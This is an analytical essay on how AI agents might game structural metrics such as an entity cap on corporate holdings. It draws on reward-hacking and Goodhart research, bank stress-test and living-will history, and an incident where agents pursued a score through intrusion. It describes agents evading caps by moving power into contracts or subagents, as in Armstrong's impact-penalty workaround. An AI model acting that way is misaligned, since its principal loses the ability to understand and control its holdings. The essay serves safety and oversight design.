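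An agent with a cap on entities would not need to break in anywhere to learn the measure, because its principal has already told it. The incident is strong evidence that agents can pursue a score in ways their developer never wanted, but weak evidence about how often they do so in ordinary work, since a cybersecurity evaluation is an unusual setting. It also involved clear wrongdoing, whereas an agent that signs a swap to stay within a cap breaks no rule, so training that discourages theft and intrusion might do little to discourage the swap.

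Blair-Stanek and colleagues measured a related weakness, models' tendency to accept a scheme when asked whether it is arguable. They changed one step in each of the 36 tax strategies so that the strategy would certainly fail, and a competent tax lawyer would have rejected all 36. They then asked four models whether each strategy was at least "viable".

| Model | Failed strategies it called viable | Share |
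|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 36 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 of 36 | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 of 36 | 86% |

The first three models rejected every strategy when asked whether it was "correct", although Blair-Stanek and colleagues had reworded the failing steps until the models rejected them. Even so, a capped agent that asks itself whether a structure arguably complies will probably approve more structures than one that asks whether its principal would be content with the result. These figures come from models answering questions in 2025, so they don't show how often a current agent would act on a bad answer.

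### Power that an agent places elsewhere

Researchers on AI safety have studied a similar problem in a more abstract form. An impact measure is a penalty meant to stop an AI agent from changing the world too much or becoming too powerful. One version, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of test goals that the agent is not actually trying to achieve. For each action, it compares how well the agent could achieve those goals after acting with how well it could achieve them after doing nothing:

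penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on test goal *i* from then on. Buying a factory would help with many goals, so the penalty would be large.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the agent could build a second agent, called a subagent, to hold the power instead. Suppose the first agent can spend $100 on any of the test goals. It builds a subagent that acquires $900 and will spend it only on the first agent's real goal. The first agent can still spend exactly $100 on any test goal, so its penalty is zero. It can then do nothing forever, at no penalty, while the subagent pursues the real goal without restriction.

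Critics of this argument reply that the penalty also covers building the subagent. A subagent willing to help with the test goals would increase what the first agent could achieve, one that competed for the same resources would reduce it, and either change would incur a penalty. The first agent would therefore have to design the subagent carefully, which may be difficult. The incentive also depends on the measure. Under another measure that Armstrong examined, the agent could build a subagent but had no reason to.

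A cap on entities has the same weakness as the penalty, because it measures only what lies inside a boundary around the agent. In the converted group, nine companies are outside that boundary because outside holders own them, but contracts return the companies' profits and control to the group.

But giving power to an outside holder is much less reliable than giving it to a subagent that shares the agent's goal. The agent needs contracts to constrain the holder, and the principal can look for those contracts. An agent could get closer to Armstrong's case by hiring another firm's AI agent to acquire and run property on its behalf, which would take one service agreement and add nothing to the entity count.

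Armstrong's argument assumes an agent that pursues its goal as far as the penalty allows. It explains why such an agent would have an incentive to move power elsewhere, but it is not evidence that today's models do so.

### Would a faithful agent object to the cap?

Developers try to train models not to behave like this. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules under which their models should follow the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code that requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

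An agent that followed such rules, and knew why its principal had set the cap, could report the problem. It might explain that replacing subsidiaries with contracts would satisfy both limits but leave the principal with more parties to consider, and ask whether the principal would prefer a higher cap or the sale of some buildings. This would be more useful than silent compliance or refusal. Ringe and Folkerts observe that courts, by interpreting the law, deal with most attempts to exploit it. An agent that interpreted its cap sensibly could prevent the problem before anyone signed a contract.

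This argument is strong if the principal has explained the cap, but an unexplained instruction to keep no more than four companies is ambiguous. The principal might want to save filing fees, in which case replacing companies with contracts could be the right response. A loyal agent that wrongly assumed this was the reason would make the substitution in good faith and leave the holdings harder to understand.

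An agent can also follow a rule against workarounds only if it recognises that it is creating one. Each management agreement or swap may have a sensible commercial reason, and nobody would object to it alone. The damage comes from the combination of all 27 contracts, and the agent might sign them over several months.

There is little direct evidence on whether this kind of training remains effective over such long tasks. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack even though the company had published rules for its models. One incident in an unusual setting cannot show how a property manager would behave, but it is a good reason not to treat published rules as a guarantee.

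Even a low error rate could matter over a long task. If an agent respected the purpose of the cap in 99% of its decisions, and its lapses were independent, it would lapse about three times in 300 decisions, with about a 5% chance of no lapses. Three stray contracts would probably do little harm. But an agent that wrongly considers it harmless to replace one company with a contract is likely to make the same mistake with the next, so its errors may be concentrated in these replacements. A short test with few such decisions could easily miss this.

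Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by giving several copies of an agent the same simulated 13-company group and asking them to earn a return over a simulated year. Some copies would have no cap, some would have a cap of four companies, and some would have the same cap with an explanation of its purpose. If the copies with the unexplained cap signed many more contracts than those with no cap, that would be evidence that agents shift complexity into contracts without being told to. If the explanation removed most of the difference, principals could reduce the problem simply by explaining the cap.

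## Can any structural metric be proof against gaming?

If explaining a cap does not stop an agent from replacing companies with contracts, a principal might look for a better metric to cap. The number of entities is one structural metric, a score that depends on the form of the holdings and not on what they do. There are many others, including some that count contracts.

### Equivalent structures with different scores

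Two structures are equivalent here if they give the same payments and the same control in every circumstance. The 13-company group and its converted version are nearly equivalent, differing mainly when an outside holder fails or stops cooperating.

Most holdings have many near-equivalents, because contracts can do most of what a subsidiary does. A structural metric depends only on form, so it can score equivalent structures differently. For example, one version of the group has 13 entities and the other has four. If the lower-scoring version is also harder to understand, the metric is open to substitution. An agent under a cap can switch to that version, keep its income and leave the principal worse informed. A safe metric would never give the lower score to whichever of two equivalent structures is harder to understand.

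Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study a similar weakness in online safety. A regulator scores a platform by running a detector over the posts it recommends, and the platform can swap a harmful post for an equally harmful paraphrase with a lower score. Burnat and Davidson prove that a platform can game any such metric if two equivalent versions of a harmful post score differently.

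Their remedy gives every version the highest score of any equivalent version. In one of their examples, some harmful posts score only 0.10 and the regulator accepts an average of up to 0.20, so a platform could recommend only harmful posts and still pass. Under the remedy, every harmful post scores at least 0.85, so at most about 24% of recommendations (0.20 ÷ 0.85) can be harmful.

This would not work well for corporate structures. The remedy requires a finite, published list of versions, but an agent can always create another equivalent structure by adding two swaps that cancel out, so there may be no highest score. A more basic problem is that some equivalent structures are harder to understand than others, whereas equivalent posts are all equally harmful. If both versions of the 13-company group had the same score, the agent would have no reason to choose the clearer one. The principal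 needs a metric that ranks equivalent structures by difficulty, which is close to measuring difficulty itself.

### A cost model of the 13 companies

A cap can make a structure more expensive and slower to review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each company costs $1,000 a year to run and takes the principal's staff one hour to review. Replacing a company requires a swap, an option and a management agreement, which together cost $1,200 a year and take five hours to review.

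| | No cap | Cap of four entities |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 4 |
| Contract bundles | 0 | 9 |
| Annual cost | $13,000 | $14,800 |
| Review time | 13 hours | 49 hours |

Without a cap, the agent has no reason to use contracts, because each bundle costs $200 more than a company. With the cap, it pays the extra $200 nine times to keep the income from nine businesses. Review time nearly quadruples, but the principal's staff do the reviewing, so an agent maximising its return can ignore the extra hours. A milder cap of ten companies would do less damage, since the group would cost $13,600 and take 25 hours to review.

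Some other assumptions reverse the result.

| Change in the assumptions | What the agent does under the cap | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Signs nine bundles | 49 hours |
| The bundles are identical, so each one after the first takes half an hour | Signs nine bundles | 13 hours |
| Every bundle takes half an hour | Signs nine bundles | 8.5 hours |
| Merging a company into its parent costs $1,100 a year, and the merged business takes 40 minutes to review | Merges nine companies | 10 hours |
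| Each of the nine businesses earns only $1,100 a year before these costs | Sells nine businesses | 4 hours |

The merger result holds only if merging costs between $1,000 and $1,200. Below $1,000, the agent would have merged the companies even without a cap, and above $1,200, it would sign contracts instead. If a bundle cost less than $1,000, the agent would prefer contracts even without a cap, so the cap would not be the reason it used them.

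The model also adds up review times as if staff could understand each item alone, but contracts that depend on one another would take longer to review. The result therefore depends heavily on how long a bundle actually takes to review, which a principal could measure by timing its own staff on a few examples.

### Counting more than companies

The obvious fix is to count contracts too. Suppose the principal assigns one point to each company and five to each bundle, with a cap of 13. The original group scores 13 and the converted group 49, so the agent can no longer make the substitution. In the model, this metric is safe from gaming because it equals the review time.

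Real contracts vary much more. The agent could put all nine bundles into one long agreement with nine schedules, which might count as a single bundle. The group would then score 9 (4 + 5), but the staff would have just as much to read. The principal could respond by counting schedules or clauses, but the agent could write longer ones. Whenever the weights make one kind of arrangement look simpler than it is, the agent has a reason to use more of it, much as banks near a surcharge threshold kept the repos that did not raise their scores.

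A graph that included contracts would reveal the conversion immediately, whether the principal counted its lines or loops or measured its longest chain. But the agent could instead sign one agreement with a bank, which could make the arrangements with the nine holders. The principal's graph would then show four companies and a bank, and the rest of the network would be in the bank's files. Even a complete graph of who owes whom would leave out the firms that credit default swaps refer to, which cause much of the difficulty in networks.

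#### Capping the total length

Total description length is the number of pages or characters needed to set out everything the group owns and has agreed to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each company's documents take 10 pages and each bundle's take 40. The original group needs 130 pages and the converted group needs 400 (4 × 10 + 9 × 40), so a cap of 130 pages would block the conversion. Combining nine agreements into one would not help the agent, because all the words would still count. Length caps are therefore better than category counts at stopping an agent from moving complexity between categories.

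A contract's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. A contract that depends on factoring a large number fits in a paragraph, and two firms with one short swap each can have three consistent outcomes. A cap on length would also encourage dense drafting. An agent might delete the worked examples from a contract and leave only the formula, which would make it shorter but harder to follow.

A principal could instead use the length of the shortest possible description, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Padding and repetition would then make little difference. Nine identical bundles would count as only slightly more than one, which roughly matches the time it takes to review them. No program can calculate this length for every text, but file-compression software can give an upper limit. The measure would not solve the problem of short contracts that are hard to price.

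A text can also refer to things outside itself. A swap that pays the total return on the shares of Company Z takes one line, whether Company Z owns one building or has signed 10,000 contracts. The principal could add to a contract's length the length of every document it refers to, and of every document those refer to. But a swap on an index of 500 large companies would then count as one of the most complex contracts in existence, even though anyone can look up the index. A contract that depends on the weather or an election may refer to no document at all.

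### When a contract contains a program

A contract can base its payments on the output of a computer program. If the contract can use any program, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what anyone can work out about the contract. The theorem applies to any property that concerns what programs do, rather than how their code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

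For example, suppose the group must pay $1 million if a certain program ever stops. The program checks the whole numbers one at a time and stops if it finds an exception to an unproved conjecture. To know whether the group could ever owe the money, the principal has to know whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that question for every program.

Rice's theorem also rules out a class of metrics. If a computer can always calculate a score, and programs that do the same thing always get the same score, then every program gets the same score. Burnat and Davidson's remedy therefore cannot work for contracts that may contain any program, because nobody could reliably group the contracts that do the same thing.

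The theorem does not apply if the language of the contracts is restricted enough. Suppose each contract ends by a fixed date, contains no open-ended loops and depends on a limited number of readings, such as prices rounded to the cent and below some maximum. A computer could then, in principle, check every case. Most real contracts are roughly like this, since somebody has to calculate each payment by the day it falls due. Even a contract that included an arbitrary program could be checked this way if it stopped the program after a million steps.

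Checking every case may still take too long, as it can with options on options. If contracts can contain arbitrary programs, checking every case becomes impossible.

Rice's theorem also concerns a single method that must give an answer for every program. A principal can avoid that requirement by rejecting any contract its software fails to analyse, although it would then reject some harmless ones too.

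### How metrics fail under pressure

Research on the general problem of optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, suggests why an entity cap fails. But most of the results depend on conditions that a capped agent only partly meets.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms:

- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect metric also selects for its errors. The group with the fewest entities is probably not quite as simple as its count suggests.
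- **Extremal:** a relationship that holds in ordinary cases can fail in extreme ones. Groups of four companies may usually be simple because they do little business, which is no longer true when a large group shrinks to four.
- **Causal:** acting on the metric can break its link to the goal. Closing companies does not necessarily reduce the business that made the group complex.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with different goals from the principal's can exploit the metric.

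Manheim and Garrabrant include "cobra effects" in their adversarial group, named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In one version, the agent changes something that affects the metric but that the principal overlooked because it had always stayed constant. An entity cap fits this version closely if subsidiaries had always done the work that contracts now do. However, Manheim and Garrabrant only classify the ways metrics fail and do not prove that every metric must fail.

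El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing a metric too far may be useless or harmful, depending on how common very large gaps between the metric and the goal are. They assume that the gap is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

Suppose the goal and the gap both follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more than the gap. Selecting for higher values of the metric then keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between the metric and the goal falls towards zero. If the goal has twice the variance of the gap and the two are uncorrelated, the goal rises on average by about two-thirds of any increase in the metric. But Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which very large gaps are much more common and tend to occur when the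 goal is low. In that example, selecting for a high metric drives the goal to its minimum.

These theorems describe selection among random cases, but an agent that designs its own structure can choose how large the gap is. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that they did not consider adversarial players. Their results also concern a metric pushed without limit, but an entity count cannot fall below one.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

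Economists have long studied a similar problem in pay. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) proves that the homeowner should pay a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind risk. The proof assumes that the unmeasured work is essential, that time spent on one task leaves less for the other, and that the builder will do some work without a bonus.

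They also give a formula for how strongly to reward a measured task when the agent has another task that the principal cannot measure at all. If the measurement is exact, the best reward is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of doing slightly more of the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The fraction is a ratio of effects on the agent's costs, and it equals the amount of the unmeasured task the agent gives up for each extra unit of the measured one.

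Suppose that in the cost model the measured task is closing companies, which saves one hour of review each time, and the unmeasured task is avoiding contract bundles, which saves five. If each closure leads to one bundle, the best reward is 1 − 5 × 1 = −4, so the principal should pay the agent to keep companies open. This applies the formula only roughly. If the agent could open pointless companies at no cost to collect the payment, the best reward would be zero.

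Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can encourage one activity by limiting the activities that compete with it, so a restriction can have the same effect as a reward. An entity cap limits companies and so encourages contracts, which are harder to measure. Their conditions hold reasonably well here, except that an AI agent may have plenty of attention to spare. Its tasks compete mainly for money and for places under the cap.

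In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same theory to AI agents and prove that an agent with limited resources will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluators do not measure. They present this as unavoidable under any training method, but the proof assumes that the score influences the agent at least somewhat beyond the principal's real objective. The result would therefore not apply to a perfectly faithful agent, and it only partly fits an agent that gains nothing from going below a cap.

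Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls behind as agents get more tools, because the tools can interact. If every pair of tools matters, evaluators have at least 55 things to check with ten tools (10 tools and 45 pairs) and at least 210 with twenty (20 tools and 190 pairs). Evaluators who can check three things per tool would cover at most 55% of the total with ten tools and 29% with twenty. The same arithmetic would apply to an agent that combined 20 types of contract.

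### What happens to things the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that ignore part of what a person values. In one example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

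Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement may raise the total at first, to 20 when all four reach 5. If it continues until diversity and well-being fall to zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the total drops to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any proxy that omits some of what a person values can eventually leave that person arbitrarily badly off. All the things the person values must compete for limited resources, so that reducing one always makes room for more of another. Extreme changes in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted thing must be able to fall far enough to cause that harm.

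For a capped agent, the proxy is its return and the omitted value is legibility. The condition about resources is doubtful, because making the holdings harder to understand does not always increase the return. In the cost model, contracts cost more than companies, so an agent without a cap gains nothing by using contracts instead, and it is the cap that creates the conflict between return and legibility.

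The same paper offers two remedies. The agent could keep everything outside the proxy constant, or the principal could update the proxy regularly, provided the agent wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough. Keeping legibility constant would require a way to measure it. Updating the proxy seems more practical, since the principal could review new contracts and revise the limits before too many accumulated.

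A proxy can also include everything and still be wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) attributes this objection to the philosopher Neth (2026) and then studies proxies with a few errors. It shows that, when there are finitely many outcomes and none is perfect, an error about a single outcome can be enough for catastrophe. In its example, a railway junction has four possible settings, and the agent values three of them correctly but gives the highest value to the one that makes two trains crash.

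Suppose an agent can choose either a company or a contract bundle for each of nine businesses, which gives 512 (2^9) possible structures. A metric could score 511 of them correctly and still lead the agent to the worst one. A principal who tested the metric on a sample of structures could easily miss the error. The theorem shows only that such a metric is possible, and it assumes the agent optimises without limit.

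### When is a proxy impossible to hack?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies, or ways of acting, in the opposite order from the true goal. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it only for the attic is hackable because the proxy then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out only if all of them together matter no more than any one thing it includes. An entity count fails this test because the contracts it leaves out can easily matter more than one company.

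They prove that if an agent can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, the only unhackable proxies are useless ones that rate every policy the same and those that rank every policy exactly as the true goal does. Suppose three structures have true legibility scores of 10, 6 and 0, and a metric ranks them correctly but scores them 10, 3 and 0. An agent that chooses between the best and the worst by coin flip averages 5 on both scales. That beats the middle structure on the metric (5 against 3) but is worse in true legibility (5 against 6). An agent with many businesses can get the same averages by putting half of them in the best structure and half in the worst.

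The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, which does not exactly match real holdings. But the freedom to mix structures probably exists in practice, so the theorem is a good reason to doubt that a simple metric could be unhackable for an agent with free choice.

Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that a useful unhackable proxy always exists when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies must not all behave like mixtures of the same two extremes. It also shows that when agents plan with an imperfect model of the world, even a finite list does not guarantee that a useful model will rank the policies safely. This matters if a principal scores structures by simulating them.

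A principal could therefore give its agent a short list of permitted structures. The principal would still have to find a safe metric for them, but if there were only ten, it could review each one and record how long the review took.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since a hackable proxy may never cause harm in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which tests whether optimising the proxy leads to worse results than a baseline policy. An entity cap can fail this test too. In the cost model, a cap raises review time from 13 hours to 49, or leaves it at 13 if the bundles are identical. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy with feedback produces one that passes this test.

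### Limiting the optimisation instead

If no practical metric is safe under unlimited pressure, a principal could reduce the pressure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But it also proves that even a crude proxy can improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for limiting optimisation from the start, because nobody can predict when optimisation will begin to do harm.

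Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which chooses at random from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best. If the metric seriously overrated one of 512 structures, an agent choosing at random from the top-scoring 10%, or 51 structures, would have about a 2% chance of picking it.

This protection depends on bad options being rare among the top-scoring structures. Under an entity cap they may be common, because the agent can keep all nine businesses only by signing contracts or merging companies. If 40 of the 51 top-scoring structures relied on hard-to-understand contracts, a random choice among the 51 would produce one of those 40 about 78% of the time.

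## Can tests of understanding replace counts?

A structural metric can give different scores to holdings that behave the same way. A principal can avoid this by measuring how the holdings behave, such as how much they would lose if property prices fell, or by testing how much its own staff can work out about them.

### Adding up exposure by its source

Look-through exposure traces gains and losses to their economic source, regardless of which company or contract they pass through. Suppose a share in Company Z costs $100, the interest rate is 5%, and three companies in the group each take a position in 10,000 of the shares. The property company buys them. The transport company signs a total return swap on them. The lending company buys calls and sells puts on them, all of which have an exercise price of $100 and expire in one year.

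| Position | Value in the accounts at the start | Loss if the share drops to $90 at once |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Swap | about $0 | $100,000 |
| Calls and puts | about $49,000 | $100,000 |

The options lose as much as the shares because, under put-call parity, the difference between the call and put prices moves dollar for dollar with the share price. Even consolidated accounts would show only about $1.05 million of assets linked to Company Z, but the group gains and loses as if it owned $3 million of Company Z's shares.

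Look-through exposure removes the reward for converting companies into contracts. If the group's three buildings are worth $1 million each, a 10% fall in their value costs it $300,000, whether it owns the building companies or has swaps on them. Because the exposure is the same either way, a principal can't use it to judge which version is harder to understand. It measures risk, so a principal who cares about legibility needs another test.

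The Federal Reserve already calculates trading losses in a similar way for the largest American banks. According to the Federal Register (2025), banks report the market value of their positions and how sensitive those positions are to risk factors such as interest rates and share prices. The Federal Reserve then applies assumed market movements to these positions. For private equity, it bases losses on fair value, whatever accounting method the bank uses.

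A total can hide how much the group depends on its counterparties. Suppose the transport company signs another swap, with a bank, that gains $100,000 when the shares fall by 10%. The group's net exposure drops from $3 million to $2 million, but it returns to $3 million if the bank fails. A principal therefore needs a second list, arranged by counterparty. The Federal Reserve runs a test of this kind on banks with large trading or custody businesses. It revalues each bank's contracts under a hypothetical market shock and then assumes the default of the counterparty whose failure would cost the bank the most.

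An agent could also place losses in scenarios that the principal hasn't tested. Suppose Company Z's shares trade at $100, and the agent sells puts on 100,000 of them with an exercise price of $70 and a week to run. If the share price falls to $90 or $75, the puts cost the group nothing on their exercise date. If it falls to $50, they cost $2 million. A principal who tests only falls of 10% and 25% would record no exposure.

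Model choice is harder to police. A building that earns $80,000 a year is worth $1 million to a buyer who wants a return of 8%, but about $1.14 million to one who accepts 7%. An agent that picks the rate can make a loss look smaller without hiding anything. The principal should choose the models itself, or at least ask for results under several.

#### What records exist today

The calculation is only as reliable as the list of contracts it uses. In 2009 the G20 governments agreed that firms should report all their over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories, the central databases that now hold records of swaps like Archegos's. A typical record includes the parties, the underlying asset, the notional amount and the current value.

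The legal entity identifier, or LEI, is a 20-character code for an entity that takes part in financial transactions. More than two million entities have one. It lets an analyst recognise the same bank in two databases even if the databases spell its name differently. The LEI register also records parent companies, but it defines a parent by accounting consolidation, so it would not link a group to a company that the group does not control, even if the group bears that company's losses.

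Trade repositories don't cover ordinary guarantees, leases or management agreements, but a principal can usually get its own group's records from them and compare those records with the agent's list. A swap that appears in the repository but not on the list would be a serious warning sign.

Where data are missing, a principal could copy one of the Federal Reserve's rules. If a bank's data for a portfolio remain too poor to use, the Federal Reserve may assign the portfolio a high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile, so poor records cost the bank money. The rule for small portfolios is weaker because it lets a bank submit no data. The Federal Reserve then assumes the median loss rate of banks with large portfolios of that kind, so a bank whose small portfolio is unusually risky would do better to submit nothing.

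### Asking questions at random

The most direct way to measure legibility is to ask questions about the holdings and time the answers. The principal would freeze the records as of a certain date, draw questions at random, and give its staff or an independent reviewer an hour to answer them from the files.

One test question might be what the group would lose if the outside holder of a building company failed. In the earlier example, the direct loss was $66,000 of the $110,000 due under the swap. A full answer would also mention the management agreement and the option.

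The agent could prepare answers in advance, for example by writing a clear summary of whatever the principal usually asks about. Testing random combinations of failures and losses makes this harder. If each question asks what happens when one or two of the nine holders fail and one of the nine businesses loses one of five possible amounts, there are 45 ways to choose the holders (9 + 36) and 2,025 possible questions (45 × 9 × 5). An agent that wanted its principal to do well on all of them would probably have to keep the contracts simple or supply a tool that calculates the answers. Either would be useful to the principal, whereas meeting an entity cap has no such benefit.

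A small test gives only a rough score. If a reviewer answers 18 of 20 questions correctly, their true accuracy could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. With 180 correct out of 200, the range narrows to 85–94%.

Somebody also has to know the right answers. For some questions, the principal can wait and see. If staff predict next month's payments, the principal can check the predictions against the bank statements. Questions about failures that never happen are harder to mark. Two reviewers can answer them independently and compare results, although they might make the same mistake. Where the contracts are consistent with several outcomes, as with two firms that hold swaps on each other, the correct answer is that the contracts don't determine who loses.

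A test based on the files can't reveal a contract missing from them, so a reviewer could score 100% on an incomplete set of records. Auditors deal with this by writing to banks and customers to confirm what a company has told them. A principal could similarly ask its agent's counterparties to list every contract they have with the group.

### Living wills as a precedent

Large banks' living wills are the closest thing to a question test in practice, because each is a long answer to the question of how the bank could fail without seriously damaging the financial system.

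In August 2014 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) criticised the plans of 11 large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Deutsche Bank. The FDIC concluded that the plans were not credible. The Federal Reserve did not make the same finding, so the harshest legal penalties did not apply, but it told the banks to improve their plans by July 2015. Both agencies objected that the plans relied on unrealistic assumptions about how customers, counterparties and regulators would behave, and told the banks to show that they could produce reliable information quickly.

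This was the banks' second round of plans. In April 2016 the regulators found deficiencies or less serious shortcomings in all eight of the largest American banks' 2015 plans, according to an analysis by the consultancy PwC on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. By 2017 the plans had improved, and one bank said it had spent $2 billion on the work and was devoting more than a million hours a year to it.

The answers also grew longer. The public sections averaged 29 pages in 2012 and more than 100 in 2017, and JPMorgan Chase's went from 31 to 170. PwC found most of them easier to read than before, but more alike than different, possibly because the banks had copied each other's good ideas or had learned what the regulators wanted to read.

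*Corporate Structures, Transparency and Resolvability of Global Systemically Important Banks* (Carmassi and Herring, 2014) points out that regulators let banks limit the public sections to information that was already public and did not require common definitions. Bank of America listed five core business lines in 2012 and 17 in 2015. PwC noted that several banks had split up their business lines without much changing what they did. A principal should therefore define the terms itself, or its agent's answers may not be comparable from year to year.

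A principal learns more from an unrehearsed exercise with a deadline than from a document a bank has had a year to write. One bank tested whether it could produce everything needed for a bankruptcy filing within 48 hours, and PwC thought regulators might adopt such tests more widely.

In June 2024 the regulators found weaknesses in the plans of four of the eight largest banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. All four concerned how the banks would wind down their derivatives. When the regulators changed the inputs the banks had chosen, the banks' methods showed material limitations. This is the strongest evidence in the record that changing the question can expose a lack of understanding hidden by a prepared answer. It also supports the suspicion that contracts remained hard to understand after a decade of work on bank structures.

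Even an approved plan may go unused. Swiss authorities had a plan for winding down Credit Suisse, another of the 11 banks criticised in 2014, but when the bank failed in March 2023 they arranged for UBS to take it over instead.

### Should the principal publish the test?

A stress test estimates how much a firm would lose in an imagined crisis. The Federal Reserve's annual test assumes a severe recession lasting nine quarters and projects the effect on each large bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The result sets the bank's stress capital buffer:

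buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year's planned dividends

If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test, and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%. With $400 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is $14 billion. The buffer can't be less than 2.5%, but above that level a bank that does better on the test needs less capital.

#### The changes of September 2026

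Banks complained for years that they couldn't see how the Federal Reserve reached its stress test results, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to make the test more transparent and its results less volatile. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the vote was 6 to 1.

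The public may now comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. Banks with large trading businesses face two market shocks instead of one, and the larger loss counts. From 2028 the buffer will depend on the average of two years' results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

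*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a memo by Federal Reserve staff, said the documentation would generally include every model's equations, variables and coefficients. A bank can therefore calculate how almost any change in its business would affect its result.

#### Will banks game it?

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who cast the only vote against the changes, compared full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. The main example in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) is the "macro hedges" that some banks bought in the late 2010s, which were cheap, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but a bank could not have afforded to keep renewing them once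 a real recession began.

Suppose a bank pays $1 million for a contract that pays $500 million if share prices halve within a month. A test that applies the whole fall at once would credit the bank with $500 million. In a real downturn, prices might take 18 months to halve. The contract would then expire worthless after the first month, and each replacement would cost more than the last.

Supervisors eventually dealt with the macro hedges. The episode shows that banks will buy contracts purely for their effect on a test. But the detailed models were still confidential at the time, so it can't show how much publishing them will increase gaming. According to *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), the 2025 proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

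Barr expects banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. If many banks choose the same assets, the test could create a new danger. Comments on the models may also push them toward lower loss estimates, because banks have reason to object only when a model overstates their losses. Barr also criticised a new revenue model for relying on the industry's estimates, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

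Aiken and colleagues at the Federal Reserve acknowledged that publication could lead banks to rely on the same models, and could delay improvements while risks built up in areas the test treated lightly. They still thought publication had meaningful benefits because academics and analysts could find errors, banks could plan better, and investors could judge each bank's risks for themselves. The banks' associations made a similar case in a statement reported by ABA Banking Journal (2025), saying that flaws in the secret models had caused needless volatility and raised the cost of credit.

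Some early evidence points to delay. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze banks' buffers at their existing levels while it worked on the changes, instead of updating them with that year's results. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) blamed the comment process. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell in the June test by the least since the 2020 reform, and that the buffers did not change. A good result might reflect stronger banks or a gentler test, and we can't tell which from the headline figure.

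The proposed calendar may keep banks from tailoring most of their balance sheets to each year's scenario. The test would start from balance sheets on 30 September, and the Federal Reserve would publish the draft scenarios around 15 October. But the Federal Reserve also planned to publish its rules for designing scenarios, so a bank could make a good guess at the scenario beforehand.

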